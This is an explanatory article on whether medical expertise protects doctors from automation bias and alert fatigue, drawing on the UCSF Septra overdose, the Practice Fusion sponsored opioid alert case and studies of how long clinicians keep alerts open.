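# Does medical expertise protect doctors from accepting automated alerts and advice unchecked?

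## Alerts, automation bias and what it would mean for expertise to protect

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders, suggested diagnoses or treatment advice. It ranges from simple, decades-old tools, such as the drug-interaction warnings in a hospital's prescribing system, to recent language models that propose a diagnosis from a written case. Hospitals install it expecting doctors to read the output and weigh it against what they know of the patient before deciding. Researchers have documented doctors closing warnings without reading them and following mistaken automated advice. Whether doctors do better than lay users, and senior doctors better than junior ones, as one might expect from their medical knowledge, depends a good deal on what "better" means.

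### How an alert reaches a doctor

A clinical alert is a message from clinical software about a patient or an order, often a pop-up that the doctor must answer before continuing. Typically, a doctor prescribes a drug in the patient's electronic record, and before the order goes through, the software checks the drug and dose against the patient's other drugs, allergies, diagnoses and recent laboratory results. If the combination matches a stored rule, the alert appears. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists several such functions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One notifies the doctor that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker. Another flags low potassium or magnesium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more toxic when potassium is low.

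Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, describe the older kind of medical AI as a set of explicit rules of the form IF this AND that THEN do something. They include drug-interaction warnings among the simple rule-bound systems already used in patient records. In that form, the digoxin rule would read roughly "IF the new order is digoxin AND the latest potassium result is below the normal range, THEN show the warning." Because the rule checks nothing else, the warning still appears if the doctor started the patient on potassium an hour ago, when it is correct about the blood test but of no use to her.

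The doctor can accept the alert and cancel the order, change the order by, for instance, lowering the dose or choosing another drug, or override the alert and go ahead with the order. Many systems ask for a reason before allowing an override. Doctors override a large share of the prescribing alerts they receive, but an override can be correct, and may well be for the patient already on potassium. An override is appropriate if reviewers, using stated criteria, judge it clinically right for that patient. Without such a review, we can't tell from the number of overrides whether doctors are using good judgement or not paying attention.

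### Ignoring the machine and deferring to it

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts after seeing many of them, most of little use. A doctor who has closed the same irrelevant pop-up forty times has correctly learned that it rarely matters. But if closing pop-ups becomes a reflex, she may also close a different one without reading it. Researchers often try to detect this by measuring dwell time, which is how long an alert stays open. If the dwell time is very short, the doctor is unlikely to have read a long message, though she may have recognised a familiar one at a glance.

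Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself. The FDA and most of the medical literature divide the resulting errors into the same two kinds. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it.

Holm and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that shows how easily a doctor can make a commission error. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain and, following the department's guideline, consults a new AI system. She has been told, and believes, that it diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. It gives condition A a likelihood of 76%, condition B 13%, and several rarer conditions a combined 11%. A fits the symptoms well enough, so she starts the treatment for A. The patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which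 that treatment is dangerous. Overruling the system would have felt to her much like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone. In an omission error, the doctor has no advice to weigh. Suppose that the digoxin patient's record contains no recent potassium result. The rule's second condition is not met, so no warning appears, and the doctor assumes it is safe to proceed.

Dismissing a warning unread and following advice unchecked are both failures to check the output against the patient, but the first disregards the machine and the second defers to it. The difference matters for remedies because if a hospital persuades its doctors to take alerts more seriously, they may close fewer warnings unread but also follow more wrong ones. One doctor can commit both failures in a single shift, closing ten interaction warnings unread and then treating the absence of an eleventh as evidence that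 the next prescription is safe. A doctor who reads and considers a warning but reaches the wrong conclusion has committed neither failure, only an ordinary error of judgement.

Researchers partly understand why people defer to automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives two explanations: people overlook cues that the output is wrong, or they regard the automation as better than their own judgement. It names a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of this deference. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. This was not a medical task, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the size and persistence of automation bias appear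 to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. But the finding about effort should still worry hospital managers, because checking in hospitals nearly always takes time.

### Three measures of protection

The claim that expertise protects doctors could mean that experts read or check more, for example by keeping alerts open longer, looking up the drug interaction or looking at the scan again. It could mean that they lose less accuracy than non-experts when the automation is wrong. Or it could mean that they still end up more accurate than non-experts, however much accuracy they lose. Studies report all three, sometimes under the same word, and one can be true without the others.

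In a made-up example, novices answer 70% of cases correctly on their own and 40% when the software gives them wrong advice. Experts drop from 90% to 60%.

| | Correct on their own | Correct under wrong advice | Loss in percentage points | Share of correct answers lost | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70% | 40% | 30 | 43% | 30, rising to 60 |
| Experts | 90% | 60% | 30 | 33% | 10, rising to 40 |

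The experts are still 20 points ahead after wrong advice, but they were also 20 points ahead before it. Wrong advice lowered both groups' accuracy by 30 points, so expertise gave no protection by that measure. In general, the experts' lead under wrong advice equals their initial lead minus however many more points they lose than the novices. If the experts had fallen from 90% to 45%, they would have lost 45 points to the novices' 30 and still finished ahead. A study that reports only final accuracy therefore cannot show that experts resist bad advice.

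The last two columns show how much the choice of measure matters. Experts lost a smaller share of the answers they would have got right than novices did (a third against three sevenths), but their errors quadrupled while the novices' errors doubled. The plain loss in percentage points seems the best default, because it counts the extra patients per hundred who get a wrong answer. However, a group that starts at 25% correct cannot lose 30 points, so very weak novices may look resistant only because they had few correct answers to lose.

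The result also depends on the baseline, because some experiments compare wrong advice with no advice and others compare it with correct advice. Suppose correct advice raises the novices to 85% and the experts, who have less room to improve, to 93%. Measured from there, the novices lose 45 points and the experts 33. The experts now appear protected, although their behaviour under wrong advice is the same as before.

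Checking alone is the weakest of the three measures, because more checking counts as protection only if it goes with better decisions. An expert might examine a wrong recommendation at length and be persuaded by it, or might reject it in a second because the error is obvious. A specialist who quickly closes an alert after correctly recognising it as irrelevant is arguably using expertise.

"Expert" also needs defining, because doctors can have two kinds of expertise. Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the field, here medicine, which researchers measure by specialty, seniority or years of practice. Task expertise is skill in the particular task that the software assists, such as reading chest X-rays. A cardiologist with thirty years of experience has a lot of domain expertise but may have only modest task expertise in reading mammograms.

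### Why experts might be protected, and why they might not

Expertise might protect doctors because experts can recognise a wrong answer. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, summarise research in which experts reach relevant knowledge faster than novices, filter out irrelevant information better and make fewer errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the mechanism in medicine. Experienced clinicians store what they know as "illness scripts", compact patterns that link a disease to its causes and signs, and they move between fast recognition and deliberate checking. Wrong advice should conflict with these patterns, which novices lack. In the chest-pain case, a specialist who had seen the rarer condition many times might notice the detail that did not fit A, even without distrusting the software beforehand.

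But knowledge helps only if the doctor uses it. A doctor who closes a warning unread does not apply her knowledge of pharmacology to it, however much she knows. If plausible advice arrives before she has formed her own view, she may see no reason to search her memory for alternatives. The ability to recognise a wrong answer helps least with omission errors, because when the system gives no alert there is no wrong answer to recognise. Holm and colleagues list conditions that make automation bias more likely, including heavy workload, complex tasks and shortage of time, and these affect senior doctors as well as junior ones. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research largely from aviation and other control tasks, and concluded that experts and novices alike are susceptible.

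Vinas and colleagues tested part of this. They recruited 120 doctors through an online survey platform and, after attention checks, kept 105, who had practised for 13 years on average. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease. The researchers told them that an AI system had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. In fact, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered, so they had evidence against the labels. They still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. When asked afterwards to rate its effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, though the correct answer was 50 for both. In a second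 experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it.

That is decent evidence against the idea that medical training gives doctors a general habit of testing a label against outcomes. It is much weaker evidence about recognition, because the researchers invented the disease and the drug so that prior knowledge could not help. They had found the same pattern in anonymous internet users in an earlier study, but neither study included both doctors and lay people, so we can't tell whether the doctors were misled less.

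How much expertise protects doctors from bad advice depends on why they accept it. If they mostly lack the knowledge to recognise the mistake, experts should do clearly better, but seniority should matter little if the main problem is that doctors don't check. Sánchez reads the research on diagnostic error in general as finding that gaps in knowledge and cognitive biases contribute to a comparable degree, which would suggest that expertise gives partial protection at best. A doctor who is confident in her own judgement also has less reason to defer to a mistaken recommendation, but more reason to dismiss a correct warning.

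Rules in the United States and the European Union already treat a competent reviewer as a safeguard. In the United States, a 2016 statute excludes decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth, as the FDA interprets it, is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so rely primarily on their own judgement. The agency's examples assume a clinician with enough time and training to do so, and software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because that time is lacking. The guidance is non-binding, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the current version, from January 2026, supersedes that of 2022. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text of the AI Act's article on human oversight as amended to 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply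 high-risk AI systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover AI-enabled medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date they start to apply to AI in regulated products. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Relying on competent reviewers is reasonable if they check more or lose less accuracy when the advice is wrong,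 but much harder to justify if they are only more accurate to begin with.

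## An overdose warning dismissed and a sponsored opioid alert followed

Hospitals relied on competent reviewers long before regulators did. At the medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), a doctor enters a child's drug order, a pharmacist approves it and a nurse gives the drug. In 2013 all three let through an order for 38.5 tablets of the antibiotic Septra instead of one, and a 16-year-old boy swallowed the tablets.

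### How the order got through

The fullest account comes from Robert Wachter, a senior UCSF physician who specialises in patient safety. He told Perna (2015), in *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor*, that he sat in on the hospital's root cause analysis, its formal inquiry into the error. He then interviewed the people involved and built a book, *The Digital Doctor*, around the case.

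The boy had a rare condition that causes repeated infections, and at home he took one Septra tablet twice a day. He had come in for a colonoscopy. *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015), a review of the book, explains how the wrong order arose. A resident, a doctor still in specialist training, had first entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The pharmacist asked her to change it to 160 mg, which is one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total. But the hospital had configured the software to keep whichever unit the doctor had used last, so it recorded 160 mg per kilogram, or one tablet for every kilogram the boy weighed. The order came to 6,160 mg, so he must have weighed about 38.5 kg.

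Wachter recounts in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that an alert then identified the resident's order as an overdose and that she clicked out of it. The alert was correct, and she knew enough to see that, because she had just tried to order the right dose. *Alert Fatigue*, a patient-safety primer, reports that her colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts" and treats this advice as a large part of the cause.

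The advice to "just ignore the alerts" had some justification. The same primer describes the vast majority of alerts from prescribing systems as clinically inconsequential, and concludes that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. By Wachter's count, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. (His figures in the millions include alarms from bedside monitors in intensive care.) If reading an alert properly took ten seconds, the pharmacists would have spent about 440 hours a month reading alerts, the full working time of nearly three people, and the doctors about 83 hours. A hospital could pay for that time, but individual doctors and pharmacists had to find it between other tasks, and most of the reading would have gained them nothing. However, the advice gives a new doctor no way to pick out the rare alert that matters.

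The order went next to the paediatric pharmacist. In *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of the book, Wachter writes that the pharmacist had to sign off all medication orders on the children's service because the hospital let no order pass straight from doctor to nurse. The pharmacist also received an alert and clicked out of it. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says the pharmacist was working with three other pharmacists in a space the size of a camper van, while alerts came up on every other medication.

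It is less clear whether the pharmacist noticed the dose. Mark Graban, who had read the book before conducting the Lean Blog interview, recalled that the pharmacist knew the doctor was good and assumed there must be some new protocol. If so, the pharmacist saw the number and explained it away because he trusted a colleague. Wachter did not dispute this in the interview, but he himself attributes the error to people ignoring alerts after seeing too many. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* attributes a very similar guess, about a research programme, to the nurse, so Graban may have merged two people's reasoning. The distinction matters because failing to read an alert is a different problem from reading it and deferring to the doctor.

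When orders were on paper, someone would have counted out the tablets by hand. Wachter thinks a technician pouring them from a jar would have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a physician's blog post, makes the same guess about a pharmacist twenty years earlier. But in 2010 UCSF had installed a $7 million robot that takes tablets off the shelves and seals them in bar-coded packages. Rough Type, the writer Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes a passage of the book in which the pharmacist explains that technicians only sorted the robot's packages by location. The hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. For this order, it packed exactly what was specified.

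The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward that day. The dose seemed like a lot to her. According to The World, she considered checking with the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. She scanned the barcode on the first tablet. The scanner checks whether the drug matches the order, not whether the order makes sense, so it prompted her to scan 38 more, including a half tablet. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist must have approved the order. Salber reports that the boy's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. He took them all. Hours later he had a grand mal seizure, a convulsion of the whole body, and stopped breathing. He survived after about an extra week in intensive care.

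### Where knowledge was missing and where it went unused

When the resident typed the order, she did not realise that the software was still set to milligrams per kilogram. Knowing more pharmacology would not have told her this, and a senior physician who was new to the system could have made the same mistake. But when the alert appeared, she had all the medical knowledge she needed, and she would almost certainly have seen the mistake if she had read the alert and looked at the total. A hard stop would have refused the order outright, but an ordinary alert works only if the doctor reads it. She had learned from colleagues, and presumably from experience, that reading alerts was a waste of time.

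The pharmacist is an even clearer case of unused knowledge. He specialised in children's medicines and had named the correct dose for this patient, so he was well placed to recognise the error. He may not have read the alert, in which case greater expertise in drug dosing would have made no difference, or he may have read it, assumed that the doctor had a reason, and trusted her signature over his own knowledge.

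The nurse knew less, since she may not have known the usual dose of Septra and she misunderstood what the scan could establish. Wachter told Lean Blog that she expected the barcode scan to show for sure whether the order was right. Yet she knew enough to doubt the order, since she told him that she knew the dose was weird. She then accepted an automated confirmation in place of her own judgement, which is automation bias, and giving the tablets was in effect a commission error. The same order therefore led to both failures, as the resident and the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning and the nurse deferred to a reassuring but irrelevant scan. Deference to people probably contributed too. Wachter describes a nurse who did not want to look dumb and did not feel she had permission to stop the process, and KevinMD mentions a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority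 or the computer.

The specialist in children's drugs did no better than the resident, who was still in training, and only a nurse with ten months at the hospital hesitated and tried to check. This is only weak evidence that expertise gave no protection, because the nurse was looking at 39 wrapped tablets, while the other two saw the order on a screen among many others. The resident might well have stopped too if she had been filling the cup.

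We also know about this order only because nobody stopped it. When an experienced pharmacist reads an alert and cancels an overdose, the patient isn't harmed and nobody investigates or writes a book about it. UCSF's pharmacists may have caught many such orders that year, and senior ones may have caught more than junior ones, but this story wouldn't show it. Wachter told Perna that he saw at once that the case was perfect for illustrating how computers create new kinds of error. That is a good reason to write about it, but a case chosen for that reason may not be typical. He also interviewed the participants after they had learned what happened to the boy, so the nurse may remember her doubts as stronger than they were. Only records of many alerts can show how common such quick dismissal is.

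The case suggests why seniority might help less than expected. *Alert Fatigue* reports that the problem grows with exposure to alerts and heavier use of ordering systems. A doctor who has used the same software for ten years knows more medicine than a new resident, but she has also closed far more useless pop-ups. One overdose can't show whether her greater knowledge outweighs the added fatigue.

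### An alert designed to sell opioids

Staff at UCSF dismissed a correct alert. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, added an alert to its health record software that doctors would often have been right to dismiss but may have followed. The company generally gave doctors the software for free and earned money in other ways, including payments from drug companies for creating alerts. Tens of thousands of clinicians used it during millions of patient encounters a month.

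In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. In the department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), which suspended the criminal charges for three years on conditions, the company admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in exchange for using its software to influence prescribing. The civil claims also cover thirteen other sponsored alert arrangements, and they remain allegations except where they overlap with the admitted conduct. The documents call the drug company "Pharma Co. X", but the department later identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. Purdue paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million between April and December 2016 and pleaded guilty to federal charges that included a kickback conspiracy.

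The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the document that sets out the charges, describes how the alert came about. Purdue sold extended-release opioids, highly addictive painkillers that act over many hours. Purdue and Practice Fusion began talking in late 2013, and at first they considered using Practice Fusion's software to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioid treatment, including whether they had a history of substance abuse. They did not pursue an alert for abuse risk and instead developed one to raise sales. By March 2015 a Practice Fusion employee was writing to colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling and that doctors were hesitant about high doses. Practice Fusion's presentation to Purdue that month listed as targets patients who had never taken opioids and patients on short-acting ones.

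Practice Fusion's alerts appeared while the doctor had a patient's record open, and used the information in it to suggest something to consider, assess or document. The pain alert prompted the doctor to assess and treat the patient's pain and listed possible treatments, including opioids. According to the *Information*, it suggested these options without regard to whether each was medically appropriate. Purdue's leading product was labeled only for pain severe enough to need daily, round-the-clock, long-term treatment, in patients for whom alternatives were inadequate. But the Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that the alert offered extended-release opioids as an option for moderate pain, whether or not other treatments might have worked.

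Practice Fusion's staff also forecast what the alert would earn. Using one version of their model, they predicted 2,777 additional patients, between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, and a return to Purdue of 5.8 to 7.8 times its costs. An employee told colleagues to leave the return on investment out of the written proposal and talk the client through it instead. These figures are good evidence of intent but poor evidence of what doctors would do, because the staff who produced them were trying to close a sale, and the company's "urgency" to generate revenue appears in an internal email from that April.

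### Did doctors follow it unchecked?

The system produced more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement states only that between 2014 and 2019 users of the software wrote "numerous prescriptions" after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped design. That covers all the sponsored alerts, not just the opioid one, and the announcement does not compare the prescriptions with what the same doctors would have written without the alerts.

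If the alert had brought in the 2,777 new patients that the sales model forecast, that would have been about one for every 83,000 alerts. The comparison is rough, since the forecast and the alert count cover different periods and many patients must have triggered the alert repeatedly. But even if the true effect was a hundred times the forecast, it would come to about one new patient per 830 alerts. An alert like this can earn many times what it cost even if doctors ignore it nearly every time. The case is therefore compatible with a great deal of alert fatigue, and the number of alerts is not evidence that doctors deferred to them. The harm could still be serious, because 2,777 is a lot of people to start on an addictive drug.

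A prescription that followed the alert was a commission error only if the alert changed the doctor's decision and the drug was wrong for the patient. The doctor accepted the alert unchecked only if they did not weigh the suggestion against the patient's history. We cannot tell any of this from the order of events. Many of the patients were presumably in pain, and some would have received an extended-release opioid regardless. Some doctors may have taken the alert as a reminder to ask about pain, asked, and then made a sound decision. Others may have responded to Purdue's marketing outside the software. Even if doctors who saw the alert prescribed more of these drugs than doctors who did not, the alert might not be the cause, because doctors with more pain patients would probably see it more often and also prescribe more opioids.

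The alert could still plausibly have worked, even on doctors who knew a good deal about opioids. The U.S. Department of Justice writes that Purdue's employees expected it to keep pain "top of mind" and so lead doctors to switch more patients to the company's products. A prompt to assess pain, followed by a list of real treatments, contains nothing obviously false for an expert to recognise. It would influence a doctor mainly by changing what she thought about.

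Looking up the guideline behind the alert might not have helped her much either, because the sponsor could have picked it. The Department alleges that Practice Fusion let drug companies select the guidelines their alerts were based on, set the criteria for when the alerts appeared and in some cases draft the wording. The proposal to Purdue also called for "unbranded" messages, so she would have seen no product name to make her suspicious. Her best defence was what she already knew, such as the limits on the drug's label.

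That label also restricted prescribing to clinicians who were knowledgeable about potent opioids for chronic pain. Researchers could test whether such expertise matters by showing the alert to some doctors and not to others with similar patients, then checking whether pain specialists changed their prescribing less than family doctors did. Prosecutors didn't need this comparison because their case was about the payment and its purpose, and the UCSF inquiry didn't need it either, so we can't tell from either event whether more expert doctors handle alerts better.

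## How long doctors look at alerts before closing them

Robert Wachter, who investigated the Septra overdose, later joined a team that timed how long clinicians in another hospital system kept alerts open. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) used logs from Duke University's hospitals and clinics in North Carolina to measure this time, called dwell time. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) had introduced the measure as a way to evaluate alerts that interrupt a doctor's work. The software records when each alert appears and closes, so a team can time a million alerts without observing clinicians.

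### A million pop-ups at Duke

Over 17 months from June 2015, Duke's system showed 1,226,644 pop-ups to 3,796 clinicians. The clinicians were attending physicians (fully trained doctors who supervise others), residents, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The team had to leave out drug-interaction warnings, which doctors see while prescribing, and duplicate-drug alerts because the software did not record accurate times for them.

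Clinicians closed 67% of the alerts about hospital inpatients in under 3 seconds, and 26% in under 2. They were slower in the outpatient clinics, where they closed 39% in under 3 seconds.

That is too fast to read even a simple message. One of the most common alerts appeared when nobody had entered a weight for calculating the patient's doses. Its message, which included the reason for needing a weight and a request to enter one, was 36 words long. That takes nine seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about four words a second. Clinicians closed inpatient alerts of this type after a median of 2.1 seconds, enough time to read about eight words.

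But doctors may not have needed to read the alert in full. Someone who has seen the dosing-weight alert fifty times can recognise it from its layout or first few words and know at once what to do. Elias and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, though they think many of the closures in under 2 seconds were probably habitual, with little conscious intention.

How clinicians closed an alert is also a poor guide to whether they read it. The median dwell time was 2.2 seconds for inpatient alerts they accepted and 2.5 seconds for those they cancelled, so a hospital can't assume that accepted alerts were read. Dwell time rose to 7.1 seconds when the alert required a typed answer or a choice from a menu, but some of the extra time must have gone on typing and choosing.

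Clinicians spent longer on alerts about patient safety, such as warnings against giving iodine-based contrast dye to a patient with poor kidney function. The median was 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for other alerts. This suggests that clinicians noticed within a second or two that the safety alerts were more serious. However, Elias and colleagues point out that safety alerts were also rarer, perhaps harder to interpret, and more likely to need a typed reply or a changed order. Clinicians still closed a quarter of the inpatient safety alerts within 2.3 seconds.

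The logs also covered the introduction of a new alert that asked some outpatient clinicians to explain or respond to a patient's uncontrolled blood pressure. Median dwell time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 seconds from the third month on. It could have fallen because the clinicians had learned where to click or because they had stopped thinking about the question.

Attending physicians spent an average of 174.0 seconds a month on alerts and residents 174.8, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants spent 130.3. Elias and colleagues attribute these differences largely to how many alerts each group saw, not to time per alert. There is no sign that senior doctors spent longer on each alert, although monthly totals are a crude measure of this.

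Clinicians who saw the most alerts spent almost as long on each one as everyone else, a smaller difference than alert fatigue would suggest. The top 5% saw 41% of all the alerts, about 169 each per month. Their monthly totals work out to an average of 4.7 seconds per alert, compared with about 4.9 for everyone else. These averages are well above the medians because a few alerts stayed open much longer than the rest. The typical clinician saw only 12 of these alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. Elias and colleagues conclude that the time alerts take is unlikely to cause the fatigue, and they suspect the interruptions instead.

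### Who sees the alert on a ward round

A log records when an alert closed but not whether anyone looked at it. For *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds*, Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues (2011) shadowed 46 doctors in 14 specialty teams at a Sydney teaching hospital and noted which alerts they read. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a trade-press report on the study, the doctors entered 96 medication orders, about half of which triggered at least one alert, and read 17% of the alerts. Two of the researchers, Westbrook and Baysari (2019), later reported in *Nudging hospitals towards evidence-based decision support for medication management* that the doctors changed no orders in response to the alerts.

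The division of labour on a ward round explains much of this. A senior doctor decides on the drug at the bedside, but a junior doctor usually types the order, and the software shows its warning to whoever is typing. Some seniors called out the drug names from the bedside to a junior at a computer in the hallway. The junior then received a warning about a decision that a much more senior doctor had made. The juniors never told the team that an alert had appeared, so the senior doctors never saw the warnings and could not apply what they knew about the interaction or the dose.

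In *Junior doctors' prescribing work after-hours and the impact of computerized decision support*, Jaensch, Baysari and colleagues (2013) then shadowed 12 junior doctors at the same hospital between 4.30 and 10.30 pm. The junior doctors, working without the seniors, read 78% of 113 alerts.

The juniors' greater attention in the evening is more likely due to being away from the round than to making their own decisions. A junior working alone can stop for ten seconds without holding anyone up. On the round, a team is waiting, a consultant is talking and the next patient is a few steps away. The juniors had copied 78% of their 306 orders from the emergency department's paper charts, so most of the decisions were other people's. They also read a similar share of alerts whether they were copying an order or making one.

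The juniors changed an order after only six of the alerts, though, or about one in every 15 they read. Jaensch and colleagues take this to mean that the information was often not clinically relevant. Changes were even rarer in the hospital's intensive care unit. For *Evaluation of hospital-wide computerised decision support in an intensive care unit*, Santucci, Day and Baysari (2016) shadowed 20 doctors there for about 62 hours, on and off ward rounds. The doctors read fewer than half of 166 alerts and changed four orders. The unit's own procedures, such as a daily round on infections, made many of the alerts redundant.

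An English hospital study, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, found similar evidence on ward rounds. Researchers observed 18 staff and 119 alerts, and staff were more likely to override an alert during a round than at other times. The difference was clear for alerts about the risk of blood clots but not for reminders to review antibiotics. The study recorded what staff did about alerts but not whether they read them.

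These are small studies, and the doctors knew that someone was following them, which probably made them read more than usual. Still, the difference between 17% and 78% is large, and both figures came from junior doctors at the same hospital. Circumstances can evidently matter a great deal even when medical knowledge is roughly the same.

### How closing an alert becomes a habit

Psychologists describe a habit as an action that a familiar cue triggers without much thought. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) lists three conditions for a habit to form: a stable setting, frequent repetition, and an outcome that rewards the action. Pop-ups meet all three because they tend to look alike and appear at the same point in the work, they come often, and closing one takes the doctor immediately back to the screen she wanted. If closing it was a mistake,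 she may not find out for hours, if at all.

Wang and colleagues tested this account on a single alert at a hospital campus in Singapore. It appeared when a patient had had a urinary catheter for an extended period, which carries a risk of infection, and prompted the doctor either to order its removal or to give a reason for keeping it. The doctor could also dismiss the alert, but it would return the next time she opened the patient's record. Between March 2017 and December 2018, 1,152 physicians received the alert 66,049 times. They dismissed it 91% of the time, and they dismissed 73% of all alerts within 3 seconds. The average time a physician took fell from 5.9 seconds at the first encounter to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

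To measure the strength of the habit, the researchers gave every physician a score that started at 0 and moved after each alert:

new score = old score + rate × (latest action − old score)

The latest action counts as 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 if she answered it. With a rate of 0.05, one of three the researchers tried, a physician's score reaches 0.40 after she dismisses ten alerts in a row and 0.95 after sixty. Answering one alert then lowers it only to 0.91. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, her odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. Physicians dismissed 91% of the alerts overall, so this would raise the chance of dismissal to roughly 94 or 95%.

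This is suggestive, but the score is a running average of past dismissals, so the main result is that doctors who have been dismissing the alert go on dismissing it. Wang and colleagues compared each physician with herself over time, which removes lasting differences in how careful physicians are, but not every other reason to repeat a dismissal. For example, a doctor who opens a record to check a blood result, but isn't deciding about the catheter, has the same reason to close the alert on every visit. The researchers do not claim to have shown that habit caused the dismissals.

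The 91% also overstates how badly the alert failed, because the alert came back after every dismissal until a doctor answered it. If a doctor closes it nine times while busy and deals with the catheter on the tenth, the dismissal rate is 90% even though the alert worked. But giving a reason the first time would have spared her the next nine interruptions. A doctor who had properly considered the catheter would have had good reason to do that, so repeated dismissal does look more like reflex than judgement.

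Interns, residents, fellows and attending physicians had similar patterns of dismissal times. This is more informative than it would be for most alerts, because nobody at the hospital had seen this one before March 2017. The senior doctors had not spent years learning to close it, though they had presumably closed many others. Neither interns nor attending physicians were consistently less prone to dismissing the alert out of habit. The link between past and present dismissal was stronger for interns, but for dismissals in under 2 seconds it was, if anything, stronger for attending physicians.

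In the Sydney study, doctors read 17% of their alerts on ward rounds and 78% during evening work. Wang and colleagues misread these figures as a comparison between senior and junior doctors, but juniors received most of the alerts in both settings.

An experiment can separate the effect of exposure to alerts from everything else that changes over a doctor's career. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) recruited 127 university students who had never used a prescribing system. They told the students the study was about usability and asked them to work as fast as possible. Each student entered 60 fictional orders. Depending on the group, alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, and either few or many of the alerts pointed to a real error. Then everyone entered the same 20 orders and saw the same 10 alerts.

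Students from the 10% group kept these alerts open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups. Earlier exposure shortened dwell time, but whether the earlier alerts had been relevant made no difference. This doesn't fit the common view that people learn to stop reading alerts because of irrelevant ones. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students couldn't learn which alerts deserved attention because nobody told them whether their responses were right. They add that hospital doctors rarely get such feedback either.

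The time students spent on an alert did not predict whether they responded correctly, and all three groups handled between 86% and 91% of the alerts correctly. This counts against treating a short dwell time as a failure in itself. But even the fastest group typically took ten seconds, which is long enough to read a short message, so the experiment can't show how accurate people are when they take only two seconds. The students also had little medical knowledge to help them recognise an alert at a glance.

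### Too many alerts, or the same one too often

Two common explanations of alert fatigue are overload, in which a clinician faces more information than she has time to sort, and desensitisation, in which a particular alert loses its effect as she gets used to it. If desensitisation is the main cause, long-serving doctors should respond least to old alerts. If overload is the main cause, doctors' responses should depend on how much information is on the screen that day rather than on their experience.

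Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both with three and a half years of records from 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. They measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not how long they looked at them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. These results mostly fit overload, but clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which Ancker and colleagues suspect is due to some unmeasured feature of the patients.

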